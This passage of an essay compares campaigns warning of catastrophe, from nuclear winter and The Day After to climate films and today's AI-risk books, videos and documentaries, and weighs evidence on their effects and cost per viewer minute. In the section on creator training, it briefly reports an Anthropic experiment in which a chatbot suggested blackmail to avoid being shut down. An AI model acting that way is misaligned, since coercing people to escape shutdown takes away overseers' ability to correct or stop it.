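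In their account, soot from the fires rises high into the air and absorbs sunlight, so the upper air warms while the ground goes dark and cold. Warm air above cold air suppresses the rain that would normally wash the soot out. For a war of several thousand megatons, the five scientists calculated that daylight could fall to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons, about one percent of the world's arsenals, might have severe effects if the bombs fell on cities. In a companion paper, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and colleagues, including Sagan, wrote that they could not exclude human extinction.

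Sagan presented nuclear winter to the public before most of his colleagues could read the paper. He was already the best-known science presenter in America because of his television series *Cosmos*. His article on nuclear winter appeared on 30 October 1983 in Parade, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the country. A public conference opened in Washington the next day, with a satellite link to scientists in Moscow. The journal Science published TTAPS on 23 December, almost eight weeks after the Parade article. The work had gone through some review, because about a hundred scientists had discussed a draft at a closed meeting in April. But scientists who had missed that meeting could not check the figures until the paper was published, and by then the public already knew the phrase "nuclear winter".

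Sagan also used the result to argue for arms cuts in the winter issue of Foreign Affairs. He suggested that a nuclear winter might begin somewhere around 500 to 2,000 warheads, and he urged the superpowers to cut their arsenals below that level. This was his most specific recommendation, and it depended on a threshold that was one of his least certain estimates.

Other modellers soon produced milder estimates. The TTAPS team had treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds, seasons or the heat that oceans store. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, used a three-dimensional model that included all of these. In 1986 they reported that land in the northern mid-latitudes would cool by roughly 10 to 15 degrees in summer, and they judged the apocalyptic version of the theory extremely improbable. Newspapers took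 up the phrase "nuclear autumn", which understated the failed harvests and mass starvation that Thompson and Schneider still expected. Sagan and the rest of the TTAPS team lowered their own estimates in 1990.

A year later Sagan made a testable forecast. When Iraq threatened to burn Kuwait's oil wells, he warned that the smoke might reach the upper atmosphere and disrupt the monsoon on which South Asian farmers depend. He debated the physicist Fred Singer, who expected the smoke to come down within days, on ABC's *Nightline*. Retreating Iraqi troops later set fire to more than 600 wells. The sky over the Gulf went dark at noon and temperatures there dropped by several degrees, but little of the smoke rose high enough to spread around the world, and the monsoon still came. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes.

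The Kuwait fires tested only part of the theory, because a burning city can produce a firestorm whose heat drives smoke much higher than scattered oil well fires do. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model to simulate a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. They found that the average global temperature would fall by seven or eight degrees and would still be about four degrees lower after ten years. The original team had expected the worst to pass within months. Robock's group also modelled a war between India and Pakistan with a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs, the kind of exchange that Bostrom had left off his list of existential risks. It cooled the world by more than one degree, enough to damage harvests far from the fighting. A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory disagreed in 2018. Its fire simulations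 put much less soot into the upper atmosphere, so the regional war hardly affected the climate.

The basic mechanism of nuclear winter has held up better than Sagan's critics expected in 1991, though specialists have revised their estimates both up and down and still disagree about how much soot would rise. Sagan publicised the theory when its estimates were at their most extreme and least settled. Anyone who stopped following the subject after the Kuwait oil fires would reasonably have concluded that he had been wrong.

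Some people credit the nuclear winter campaign with helping to end the arms race. Mikhail Gorbachev told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in 2000 that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. Ronald Reagan raised the subject in a New York Times interview in February 1985. He recalled a 19th-century volcanic eruption that brought snow in July, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do if one volcano could have that effect.

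These remarks show that both leaders knew the claim and thought it worth repeating, but it is much harder to show that either acted because of it. Gorbachev was looking back about fifteen years, in a sentence that also praised the honour and morality of the people who had acted, and he had strong economic reasons to cut military spending. Reagan had already said in a radio address in April 1982, a year and a half before Sagan's article, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In March 1985 the Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter was possible but presented it as another argument for existing policy, including Reagan's planned missile defences, whereas Sagan had wanted deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. As with Vance and *AI 2027*, officials could believe a warning and still draw the opposite conclusion about what to do.

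Public fear doesn't follow a campaign's timetable. In a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, Powell found in survey data from the 1980s that people's sense that nuclear war was close peaked in 1982 and was already falling when Sagan's article and *The Day After* appeared.

### *The Day After*

ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983, three weeks after the Parade article. The film follows people in Kansas City and nearby Lawrence, Kansas, through a nuclear attack. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the film-makers cast local people to show what war would do to ordinary Midwesterners, and the network ran the last hour without commercials.

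In 1978 editors at a Florida newspaper, the St. Petersburg Times, asked the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, for help with a feature on what a nuclear blast would do. The association's director enlisted a freelance journalist, Nan Randall, who wrote a fictional account of a warhead exploding over the city. In *The Day After*, an article for the association, Webb (2019) thinks this account may have been an early inspiration for the film.

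Estimates of the audience for *The Day After* vary. The Bulletin gives more than 100 million viewers, nearly two-thirds of everyone watching television at the time, while Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, give over 80 million. Craig (2023), in an article also titled *The Day After* for a military history website, says that half the nation tuned in, but the United States had about 234 million people, so the other two estimates imply a share between a third and a little over two-fifths. Even the lower figure is far more than an organisation working on AI could expect to reach.

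In a memo of 3 November 1983, the White House aide Kevin Hopkins told Edwin Meese, one of Reagan's closest advisers, that the ABC film *The Day After* "could have a significant effect on public opinion". He wanted the administration either to limit the damage or to use the film to promote its own security policy. Immediately after the broadcast, ABC aired a discussion in which Secretary of State George Shultz defended the government's record and Sagan told viewers that a real war would be worse than the film showed, because of nuclear winter.

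Reagan had watched the film on 10 October, and he wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. Craig writes that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". The diary is good evidence that the film moved him. But that autumn he also attended a Pentagon briefing on the plans for nuclear war, and a NATO exercise in November alarmed the Soviet leadership. His statement of April 1982 also makes the reversal look less stark, and the film may well have strengthened a conviction he already held.

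There is better evidence on the wider public, because researchers had time to prepare. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient to them, and they had less hope of surviving one and less desire to. They felt more passive about the threat and less confident that their own political actions could help prevent a war. Even so, they were more likely to say they intended to do something against nuclear war, and this rise was largest among people who had seen the film.

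Steyaert (1985) hypothesised that the film would make viewers less willing to work against nuclear war, because it frightened them without offering a clear way to remove the threat. People in Schofield and Pavelchak's survey did feel more helpless, but they also intended to do more to prevent nuclear war. The reason isn't clear. They may have wanted to act but doubted that it would help, or some may have given the answer they thought was socially acceptable. The survey measured intentions, so it can't show how many people later joined a group or wrote to Congress.

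Many of the changes appeared in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the controversy, which filled newspapers and news programmes for weeks. That is plausible, but other Cold War news from the same fortnight could have worried the whole country and produced much the same survey results. The larger rise in intentions among viewers is somewhat better evidence that the film itself had an effect, although people who chose to watch probably cared more about the subject to begin with.

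Crossen and colleagues, by contrast, found that opinions on arms policy hardly moved. They telephoned random samples of Americans nationwide on the evening of the broadcast, some before it and some after. No new mass movement formed, and support for Reagan, if anything, went up. Shultz's appearance may have helped Reagan, or frightened people may have rallied to the president, as they often do in a crisis.

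One of the researchers, William Adams, repeated the exercise in 1987 for *Amerika*, an ABC series about life under Soviet occupation. The share of its viewers who thought military spending was too high went from 45 percent before the series to 42 percent after it, and the share who thought Americans took their freedoms for granted went from 80 to 78 percent. According to a 1987 article by the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank in Washington, Adams had found a similar result for *The Day After*. The think tank had some reason to welcome evidence that an anti-nuclear film had failed to change opinion, but the *Amerika* figures show that a series with the opposite politics did no better.

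The two studies of *The Day After* conflict less than they seem to. Schofield and Pavelchak asked mainly how people felt about nuclear war and what they meant to do, while Crossen and colleagues asked about government policy. The baselines also differ. The telephone survey began two hours before the broadcast, after weeks of publicity, so its first round of calls already included any change the publicity had caused, and it could measure only what the film added that night.

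Trippenbach and colleagues cite Schofield and Pavelchak when they count *The Day After* as a success. They are right that the film made nuclear war more salient, but the survey only partly supports their claim that it mobilised people, since it recorded intentions to act alongside a growing sense of helplessness. Neither study supports their statement, in a footnote, that the film affected "public opinion and policy on nuclear weapons". The film made people think more about nuclear war and changed their beliefs about what living through one would be like, but it didn't persuade them that the government should do anything differently.

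### Climate films

Researchers have studied the audiences of climate films more closely, and some followed up with viewers weeks or months later. *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) is a Hollywood disaster film in which global warming shuts down ocean currents in the North Atlantic, including the Gulf Stream, and starts a new ice age within days, a speed scientists regard as impossible. *An Inconvenient Truth* is largely a filmed lecture. *The Age of Stupid* (2009), a British film, combines documentary footage with scenes of an old man looking back from the ruined world of 2055.

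Anthony Leiserowitz of Yale ran two national surveys on the effects of the film *The Day After Tomorrow*, described in *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004). The first took place a week before the release and the second four weeks later. He added extra viewers to the second survey so that he could compare them with non-viewers. In a later account, Leiserowitz reports that 83 percent of viewers and 72 percent of non-viewers were concerned about global warming. Viewers were also more likely to believe that it could shut down the Gulf Stream or bring on an ice age. He concludes that a narrative film can have "social impact at scale".

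Leiserowitz doesn't calculate how much the film raised concern nationally. About ten percent of Americans saw it, so if it caused the whole 11-point gap in concern between viewers and non-viewers, it raised concern in the country by roughly one percentage point. The effect was probably smaller, because people who pay to watch a film about climate disaster may have been more concerned beforehand. Leiserowitz adjusted for demographic and political differences, but such adjustments can't account for every difference between people who saw the film and people who didn't.

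In his surveys, many Americans also said they were concerned about global warming, but fewer actively worried about it, which he suggests explains why they ranked it so low among national problems. The burst of interest around the film was short. Philip Solomon Hart and Leiserowitz tracked visits to climate websites and found extra traffic from ten days before the release until nineteen days after it. Some organisations launched their websites on the day of the release and missed the first week of this extra traffic.

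*Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) reports a survey of people in a cinema foyer in Norwich, in eastern England, before and straight after they watched *The Day After Tomorrow*. It collected 301 complete pairs of questionnaires. The audience was unusually ordinary, since only 5 percent had come because they were interested in climate or environmental films, and most had just liked the trailer. Their average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. Most viewers (61 percent) didn't change their answer, while about a quarter became more concerned and about an eighth became less so.

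The same viewers became less likely to think that they would experience climate change in their lifetimes, with the average falling from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. Lowe and colleagues think the film's absurdities made viewers doubt the real science. One participant complained that "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started". So a film can make people worry more about a danger while making it seem less likely. Both changes were small, and without a comparison group some of the rise in concern could be a demand effect, since viewers had answered the same questions two hours earlier and could guess what the researchers were looking for. Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, although the film is about neither.

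After the film, 44 percent of the Norwich viewers said they would do more than they already did about climate change, but fewer than 3 percent said they would join an environmental group or lobby the government. A month later, eleven of the viewers came to focus groups. Several said their worry had faded as daily life took over. Those who had done anything had mostly recycled more, which does little to limit climate change.

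Jessica Nolan found a similar gap after *An Inconvenient Truth*. In *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2010), she surveyed a group of cinema-goers and a group of students. After the film, both groups knew more about the causes of global warming, cared more about the environment and were more willing to cut their emissions. But when she followed up with the students a month later, their willingness had not reliably led to action. The Conversation's *Ten years on how Al Gore's An Inconvenient Truth made its mark* also mentions a British study in which people who saw clips from the film felt more able and more motivated to change how they lived. Nolan's follow-up suggests that such feelings may not lead to action.

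Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, studied purchases of carbon offsets instead of using questionnaires. Offsets are payments to projects, such as wind farms or new forests, meant to make up for the buyer's own emissions. Jacobsen obtained records of 12,902 purchases from a nonprofit seller, Carbonfund, and a list of the 1,389 American postal areas where cinemas had shown *An Inconvenient Truth*. He compared areas within ten miles of such a cinema with areas further away. People near the cinemas consistently bought more offsets, so he looked at how the gap changed when the film opened.

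In June and July 2006, when the film earned most of its box office revenue, purchases near the cinemas rose by about 50 percent relative to purchases further away. In other months, purchases in the two groups rose and fell together. This is stronger evidence than a survey of viewers, because any other cause would have had to affect only the areas near those cinemas, and only while they were showing the film. The effect was no smaller in areas that voted Republican, so the film did not influence only people who were already convinced.

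The rise in offset purchases didn't last. Jacobsen found weak signs of extra purchases in August and September, but they had stopped by October. Carbonfund's offsets usually covered one year, so buyers who were still convinced should have bought again in the summer of 2007, but purchases didn't rise a second time. Carbonfund emailed its customers often but never specifically reminded them that their year was up, and Jacobsen wonders whether a reminder might have helped.

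The 50 percent increase was also small in absolute terms. By his calculation, the film accounted for 182 of the 544 offsets that Carbonfund sold near the cinemas in those two months. If every other seller's sales rose by the same proportion, the film led people to offset about as much carbon dioxide as 5,500 American households produce in a year. He had chosen offsets partly because people buy them almost entirely out of concern about the climate, which would make an effect easy to see. If only a small part of the population sees a film, its effect on driving or heating would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

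The film may also have shifted national opinion. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who blamed human activity for global warming rose from 41 to 50 percent in the summer of 2006, and Jacobsen thinks the film plausibly contributed. Gallup's *Did Hollywood's Glare Heat Up Public Concern About Global Warming?* (2007) offers less support for such an effect. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming rose from 26 percent in March 2004 to 36 percent in March 2006 and 41 percent in March 2007, so two-thirds of the increase came before the film opened in cinemas. Gallup also points to Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005, as a possible influence. In Gallup's polls, the share who blamed human activity was 61 percent in both 2003 and 2007.

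A national decline in belief and concern about global warming soon outweighed any gains from the film. According to Smith and Leiserowitz, the share of Americans who believed that global warming was happening fell by 14 percentage points between 2008 and 2010, and the share who worried about it fell by 13. During those years the country was in recession and the parties were growing more divided over climate policy. The decline shows how easily other events can overwhelm a film's effect on opinion, though the film may still have had one, since opinion might have dropped further without it.

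The makers of *The Age of Stupid* wanted "to turn 250 million viewers into climate activists". Howell (2011), in *Lights, camera … action?*, questioned 241 viewers at an Edinburgh cinema before and after the film, and 162 of them again 10 to 14 weeks later. Straight after the film, they felt more motivated to act and more confident that they could do something. Both gains had disappeared by the follow-up. Many viewers did report some new action, such as cutting their energy use, so behaviour may outlast the feeling that prompted it. But Howell had no comparison group, and these viewers had little room to change. Before the film, 82 percent were already very concerned about climate change, and 62 percent had donated within the past year to a group that campaigned on it.

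The audiences in Howell's study and in Norwich illustrate two problems with using film in a campaign. A serious film draws people who already agree with it, while a blockbuster reaches people who don't but leaves them unable to tell which parts to believe.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Trippenbach and colleagues attributed the success of *The Day After* (1983) to living memory of bombed cities. That memory may also explain why the film changed so few opinions on policy, because most viewers already knew that nuclear war would be terrible and had decided what should be done about it. People have thought much less about losing control of an AI system. A film on that subject could teach them more and might change their beliefs more, much as *The Day After Tomorrow* gave many viewers their first idea of what the Gulf Stream does. But audiences have seen decades of films about killer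 robots, so such a film would also face the difficulty that Lowe and colleagues found in Norwich.

The nuclear and AI debates also differ in what experts dispute. Hawks and doves in 1983 disagreed about how to prevent a nuclear war but agreed that the bombs existed and would destroy cities, while scientists who disagree about AI disagree about whether the catastrophe is possible at all. The debate over nuclear winter is more like the one over AI, because nuclear winter was a forecast from models about something that had never happened. But Sagan's critics could rerun his calculation with better physics, and no comparable model exists for the behaviour of a machine more capable than its makers.

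In 1983, two governments owned nearly all the nuclear warheads, so a film that impressed one president might conceivably have mattered even if it didn't move the public. By contrast, competing private companies build the most capable AI systems, and many of the people campaigners want to alarm use those systems every day.

People disturbed by the film could also join an existing protest movement. In June 1982 around a million people had gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, a policy simple enough to fit on a placard. Climate films could give viewers a list of things to do, from changing a light bulb to buying an offset, even if most of these did little good. Viewers worried by a film about AI have no equivalent purchase to make and only a few small groups to join. Television dramas also no longer reach a third of the country, and *The AI Doc*, a recent documentary about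 AI risk, had to build its audience from individual cinema tickets and streams.

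## How organisations reach the public, and what audience figures show

An organisation that wants a large audience for a warning about AI can write a book, build its own channel, pay someone who already has viewers, train or fund new creators, or take part in a film. These methods differ in price and in who decides what the audience hears. Authors largely control the content of their books, but a campaign group that pays a popular science presenter must accept that the presenter may disagree with it. Most of the results these groups publish are audience figures, and some funders now use them to estimate how much attention a dollar buys.

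### A book

MIRI spent much of 2025 on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, according to MIRI's end-of-year appeal to donors (MIRI, 2025). The list only ranks books against others on sale in the same week, and the appeal doesn't include the number of copies sold, so the size of the readership is unclear.

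Outlets including The Guardian, The Times and Bloomberg reviewed or discussed the book. MIRI says reactions were often polarised, with some journalists calling it a must-read and others dismissing it. Yudkowsky and Soares also gave interviews to Hank Green, Sam Harris and Ezra Klein, among others. Those interviews have had millions of views, so they probably reached far more people than the book did. Part of a book's value to a campaign group is that it gives broadcasters a reason to invite the authors.

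Donors paid for most of this, because the costs of producing and promoting the book "have far exceeded any income". MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million on all its work in 2025 and about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million for outreach. Its appeal was partly a way to find out how many of its earlier donors, who had supported an institute focused on technical research, would also pay for communication and policy work. MIRI aimed for $6 million, including $1.6 million in matching money promised by another funder. It raised just over $1.8 million and secured the matching money, but still fell well short of its target.

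Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had a valuable impact on their thinking, and MIRI's staff find that strangers know more about the danger than they used to. But the members of Congress may just have been polite, and other AI news in 2025 could have made strangers more aware. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's impact. For 2026, it wanted to hire someone to measure which messages work, and it planned to produce less new material and give more help to people who warn their own audiences.

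### An organisation's own channel

80,000 Hours, a British nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on the world's biggest problems, started the YouTube channel AI in Context in 2025. Its first long video dramatises *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies build superintelligent AI within a few years. The team expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views, and by December 2025 the video had 8.9 million.

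80,000 Hours estimates that video's cost at about $160,000. Around $50,000 of this was direct spending, and the rest was the value of roughly 450 hours of staff time. A second video cost about $174,000 and drew 2.7 million views. It covers a July 2025 episode in which Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself MechaHitler. Each video took between nine and eleven weeks to make, and writing the script caused the most delay.

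The team attributes the first video's success to its story, its cinematic look and a presenter who knows the subject well. It also sent the video to the 500,000 readers of its newsletter, and used YouTube's testing tool to keep changing the title and thumbnail after release. These explanations are guesses, because there are only two videos to compare. Hank Green, a famous creator, praised the second video and urged his followers to watch it twice so that YouTube would show it to more people, but the team saw no noticeable rise in views.

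An organisation that runs its own channel fully controls its message. At AI in Context, staff write the script, colleagues and outside volunteers comment on it, and technical advisers approve it before release. Viewers still complained that both videos were fearmongering, and some found the first too speculative. One critic objected that it implied most AI experts accept the scenario's main assumptions.

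Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, is a much more expensive channel. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) first estimated its funding from the grants they could find. These included $2.785 million from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed. The channel then told them it had received $4,395,132 in grants. Someone relying on public information could therefore have identified its main backer but would have missed more than a quarter of its grant funding.

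### Paid partnerships, training and grants

In 2025 and the first months of 2026, videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received a total of just over 8,000 views, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April. One episode of Hank Green's SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million views, and another paid collaboration on YouTube received 1.6 million.

SciShow's regular viewers would have watched an episode on almost any subject, so ControlAI paid to choose the subject rather than to attract the audience. That may still be worth the money, since few of those viewers would have found ControlAI's own channel. The Inquirer doesn't give the price. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk on his channel Species, estimates that a creator can expect $30,000 to $70,000 for a video with a million views. At that rate, the SciShow episode would have cost $54,000 to $126,000, less than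 either of the AI in Context videos.

The deal evidently didn't cover Green's own opinions. He told the Inquirer that he wanted to show viewers a variety of views on AI, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype, with Bernie Sanders and with a co-author of MIRI's book. AI safety groups mostly approach science educators like him or people who already post about AI. These include the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, and Catherine Goetze, who posts tips on TikTok about using AI.

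An organisation gives up more control when it trains creators, because it can't know what they will make. The Frame Fellowship, which held its closing event in Berkeley in 2026, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about romance novels. The fellows had to devote 60 percent of their output during those weeks to AI's effects on society, and could cover workplace automation or human extinction. The fellowship was organised by Explainable, which has also run campaigns for ControlAI and the Center for AI Safety, and Mox, a venue in San Francisco.

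At the event, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research told the fellows to avoid the field's jargon. In bars and airports he tells strangers "I think we might all die", and he says they usually want to hear more. Spartz described his video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views, though that figure doesn't show how the new title affected viewers' trust.

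The Future of Life Institute gives grants through its digital media accelerator, which opened in 2025 and had funded 30 projects by April 2026. According to its application form, the accelerator plans to spend $100,000 a month. That would be $1.2 million over a full year, or about $40,000 a project if it covered all 30. The institute has also held contests, which let it judge finished work instead of proposals.

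Viewers don't always learn who paid. YouTube requires creators to declare sponsored videos and then shows a short label, so people who watched the SciShow episode should have been able to tell that it had a sponsor, though the label doesn't show who approved the script. A grant or fellowship is harder to notice, because it supports weeks or months of work and may not be visible in any one video. Leicht worries that opponents will dismiss public concern as astroturf, and this worry applies most strongly when audiences discover the funding only later. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, already blames what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI.

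### A film in cinemas

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* began with film-makers rather than a campaign group. The teams behind *Everything Everywhere All at Once* and *Navalny* first discussed it while promoting those films for the Oscars, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, appears as a father-to-be who asks experts what kind of world his child will inherit. Ted Tremper, one of the producers, sent more than 80 emails to industry leaders and received six replies. Those six people helped him win the trust of others, and eventually the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed to take part. The team interviewed more than 40 people on camera.

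Focus Features, a Hollywood distributor owned by Universal, bought the worldwide rights to the film in 2024. Campaigners gave interviews but didn't control the edit. One of them, Tristan Harris, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit best known for criticising social media. He has no financial stake in the film and hopes it will do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change.

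The film also gives AI enthusiasts a good deal of time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Movie Review*, reports that people who fear extinction and people who want AI to develop faster both praised it as fair, and he thinks each side got what it most wanted. According to Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), critics most often complained that Roher deferred too much to his interviewees. One reviewer compared the first half to "an overlong advertisement". MIRI recommended the film but also published answers to viewers' questions, insisting that the danger is not hype and calling for an international treaty.

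*The AI Doc* opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026. It took $646,020 in its first weekend and $1,271,825 over two weeks, according to the box office database The Numbers (*The AI Doc*, 2026). At an assumed $12 a ticket, about 106,000 people saw it in those two weeks, and the average cinema sold fewer than 70 tickets over the three-day opening weekend. *An Inconvenient Truth* took about $24 million in the United States in 2006, when ticket prices were lower. The trailer for *The AI Doc* had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April, more than fifty for every cinema ticket.

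Streaming may have changed this. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported in *Un documentar nou pe Netflix arată „care-i faza” cu AI-ul* (2026) that the film came to the American service Peacock on 15 May and to Netflix on 15 September. In *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026), the Center for Humane Technology wrote that hundreds of millions of people could now see it conveniently. That figure estimates how many people have access to the film, and most subscribers to a streaming service never watch most of its films.

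The center also asks viewers to share the film with five people and to host a screening. On its page *The AI Doc*, it offers a discussion guide and invites people to join a campaign called the Human Movement. The number of people who join would be better evidence of the film's effect than the number of Netflix subscribers, much as Jacobsen learned more from sales of carbon offsets than he could have from ticket sales.

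### Minutes of attention per dollar

Abramovitch recommends grants through Manifund, a charitable funding platform where Chen works. The two wanted an AI safety equivalent of GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good each does per dollar. They began with YouTube because its view counts are public, and chose a unit they call the quality-adjusted viewer minute.

The calculation starts with plain viewer minutes: the number of views, times the length of the video, times the share of it that the average viewer watches. A ten-minute video with 1,000 views, of which people watch 40 percent on average, yields 4,000. Abramovitch and Chen then multiply by three weights and divide by the cost:

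quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment) ÷ (cost − revenue)

The audience weight is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population. It rises for viewers who have more money or influence, or who are about to choose a career. Most values should fall between 1 and 10, but Abramovitch would go as high as a billion for an audience of only the American president. Under that weight, one minute of the president's time would count for more than all the time the public has spent watching the *AI 2027* video.

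Fidelity rates a minute of the video against a minute of video by Robert Miles, a British creator who was among the first to explain AI safety on YouTube. Someone who would trade ten minutes of a video for one minute of Miles's work would score it 0.1. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one the evaluator most wants to spread. A donor who mainly wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety might give 0.5 to a video that calls for a pause in AI development, and −1 to one that urges companies to speed up.

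Cost includes the market value of unpaid work, since the creators could have earned money elsewhere. Revenue from advertising and sponsors is subtracted from the cost, so small changes in revenue can greatly change the score of a channel that nearly breaks even, and a channel that makes a profit has no meaningful score. Abramovitch and Chen put the cost of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* at $750,000 over two years and its revenue at $500,000. If its revenue had been $700,000, the net cost would have fallen from $250,000 to $50,000 and the podcast would have scored five times as high with the same audience.

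*The Cognitive Revolution* and Spartz's channel ranked highest for quality-adjusted viewing minutes per dollar, and both earn money from their videos. Good channels yielded roughly 150 to 300 of these minutes per dollar. Well-made videos of five to thirty minutes did better than long podcasts and short clips. Rational Animations had the most views but ranked only eighth because it had spent far more than any other channel.

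Paying people the average global income of about $6 an hour to watch would yield 10 minutes of viewing per dollar. YouTube advertisements would yield about 8, and a Super Bowl advertisement about 24 if its mostly American audience is given triple weight. None of these figures includes the cost of making what people watch. The method still appeals to fundraisers. When Mox pitched a three-month fellowship for twenty video creators, it put the yield at about 120 viewer minutes per dollar and called this an opportunity for "attention arbitrage".

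*Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd, had 507,000 views when a reader of the ranking suggested adding it. If the average viewer watched a third of the film, or nine minutes, that makes 4.56 million viewer minutes. Shepherd won the $20,000 grand prize in a Future of Life Institute contest. Using that prize as a stand-in for the film's cost gives 228 viewer minutes per dollar.

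This figure is unweighted, so it can't be compared directly with the 150 to 300 for the good channels. It also depends heavily on both of its assumptions. It counts the prize the institute paid as the cost, rather than what Shepherd spent. If her time and expenses came to $40,000, the yield would be 114. If viewers watched only 12 percent of the film, it would be 82.

The same plain count works for other cases:

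| Work | Cost | Audience | Viewer minutes | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Context on *AI 2027* | $160,000 | 8.9 million views | 84 million | 525 |
| AI in Context on MechaHitler | $174,000 | 2.7 million views | 25 million | 144 |
| *Writing Doom* | $20,000 | 507,000 views | 4.6 million | 228 |
| *The AI Doc* in US cinemas | – | 106,000 tickets | 11 million | – |

The viewing minutes for AI in Context come from YouTube's own records, while those for *The AI Doc* are an estimate that assumes tickets cost $12 and audiences stayed for all 104 minutes. By these figures, the film's two-week run in 786 cinemas produced less than half the viewing time of the MechaHitler video. But cinema audiences probably pay closer attention than people who are also scrolling on a phone, and viewing time doesn't measure that difference.

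### What the minutes leave out

The weights can affect the score more than everything else in the formula. Abramovitch credited Miles with 31.6 million viewer minutes at a cost of $1 million, or about 32 minutes per dollar. He then gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, which raises the score to about 380. Abramovitch had asked around fifty people which AI safety YouTubers they could name, and all of them thought of Miles first. A few said that they had careers in the field partly because of his videos. Most of the fifty were people Abramovitch met at Mox or at a regular social event, so the exercise shows whom that circle watches and does not describe Miles's audience as a whole.

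The inputs were uncertain too. Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000 in grants, and that people had watched his own channel for 46 million minutes. Those figures give about 155 minutes per dollar before any weighting, five times the original estimate. Chen answered that the $1 million in the original estimate was meant to include wages Miles had given up. Both methods are defensible, but they produce very different rankings.

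Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI on TikTok and YouTube, found that the ranking understated the viewing time per dollar of his TikTok clips by a factor of ten. Abramovitch and Chen had put it at 18 minutes. Trazzi first calculated 389, then 160 after he accepted Abramovitch's higher estimate of his costs. He also said that viewers watched only about 12 percent of his most popular podcasts, whereas Abramovitch and Chen assumed 33 percent when creators hadn't sent data. That assumption was close for AI in Context, whose viewers watched 29 percent of one video and 35 percent of the other. Trazzi added that some podcasts had bought views through advertising, and he suspected this of any video with 20,000 views and only 50 likes.

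Trazzi had received a grant through Manifund and had an interest in a better score. Manifund raises money for AI safety videos and has an interest in a measure that makes such videos look cheap. It helps that Abramovitch and Chen published their spreadsheet and invited readers to enter their own weights.

Michael Dickens, another reader, questioned the use of minutes because he suspected that the hundredth minute a person watches matters far less than the first. When he divided views by dollars instead, Trazzi's TikTok clips moved to the top with 217 views per dollar. AI in Context had 36, Spartz's channel 35, *The Cognitive Revolution* 23, and Rational Animations 5. So the finding that short clips are poor value depends largely on the choice of unit. Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone has ever taken action because of a one-minute video. The total in viewer minutes is also the same whether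 one enthusiast watches for ten hours or 600 people watch for a minute each.

His reply suggests that he really wants to buy action. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi argues that evaluators should in that case count actions. His main example is *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, a video that the small channel Siliconversations released in May 2025. Its sole purpose was to persuade people to email their political representatives using a ControlAI tool. Viewers had sent more than 2,000 emails when the video had at most 80,000 views, which is at least 2.5 emails per hundred views.

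A video that ControlAI made with Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but led to many fewer emails, according to people at the two organisations who spoke to Trazzi. If it led to fewer than 2,000, each view was less than a seventeenth as likely to produce an email as a view on Siliconversations. The videos also differed in how they appealed to viewers, because Siliconversations asked for the email repeatedly while many others only put a link in the description. People who follow a small channel about AI may also have been readier to write than the millions who see a polished animation. Still, sending an email is something people did outside YouTube, and ranking the videos by emails reverses their ranking by views.

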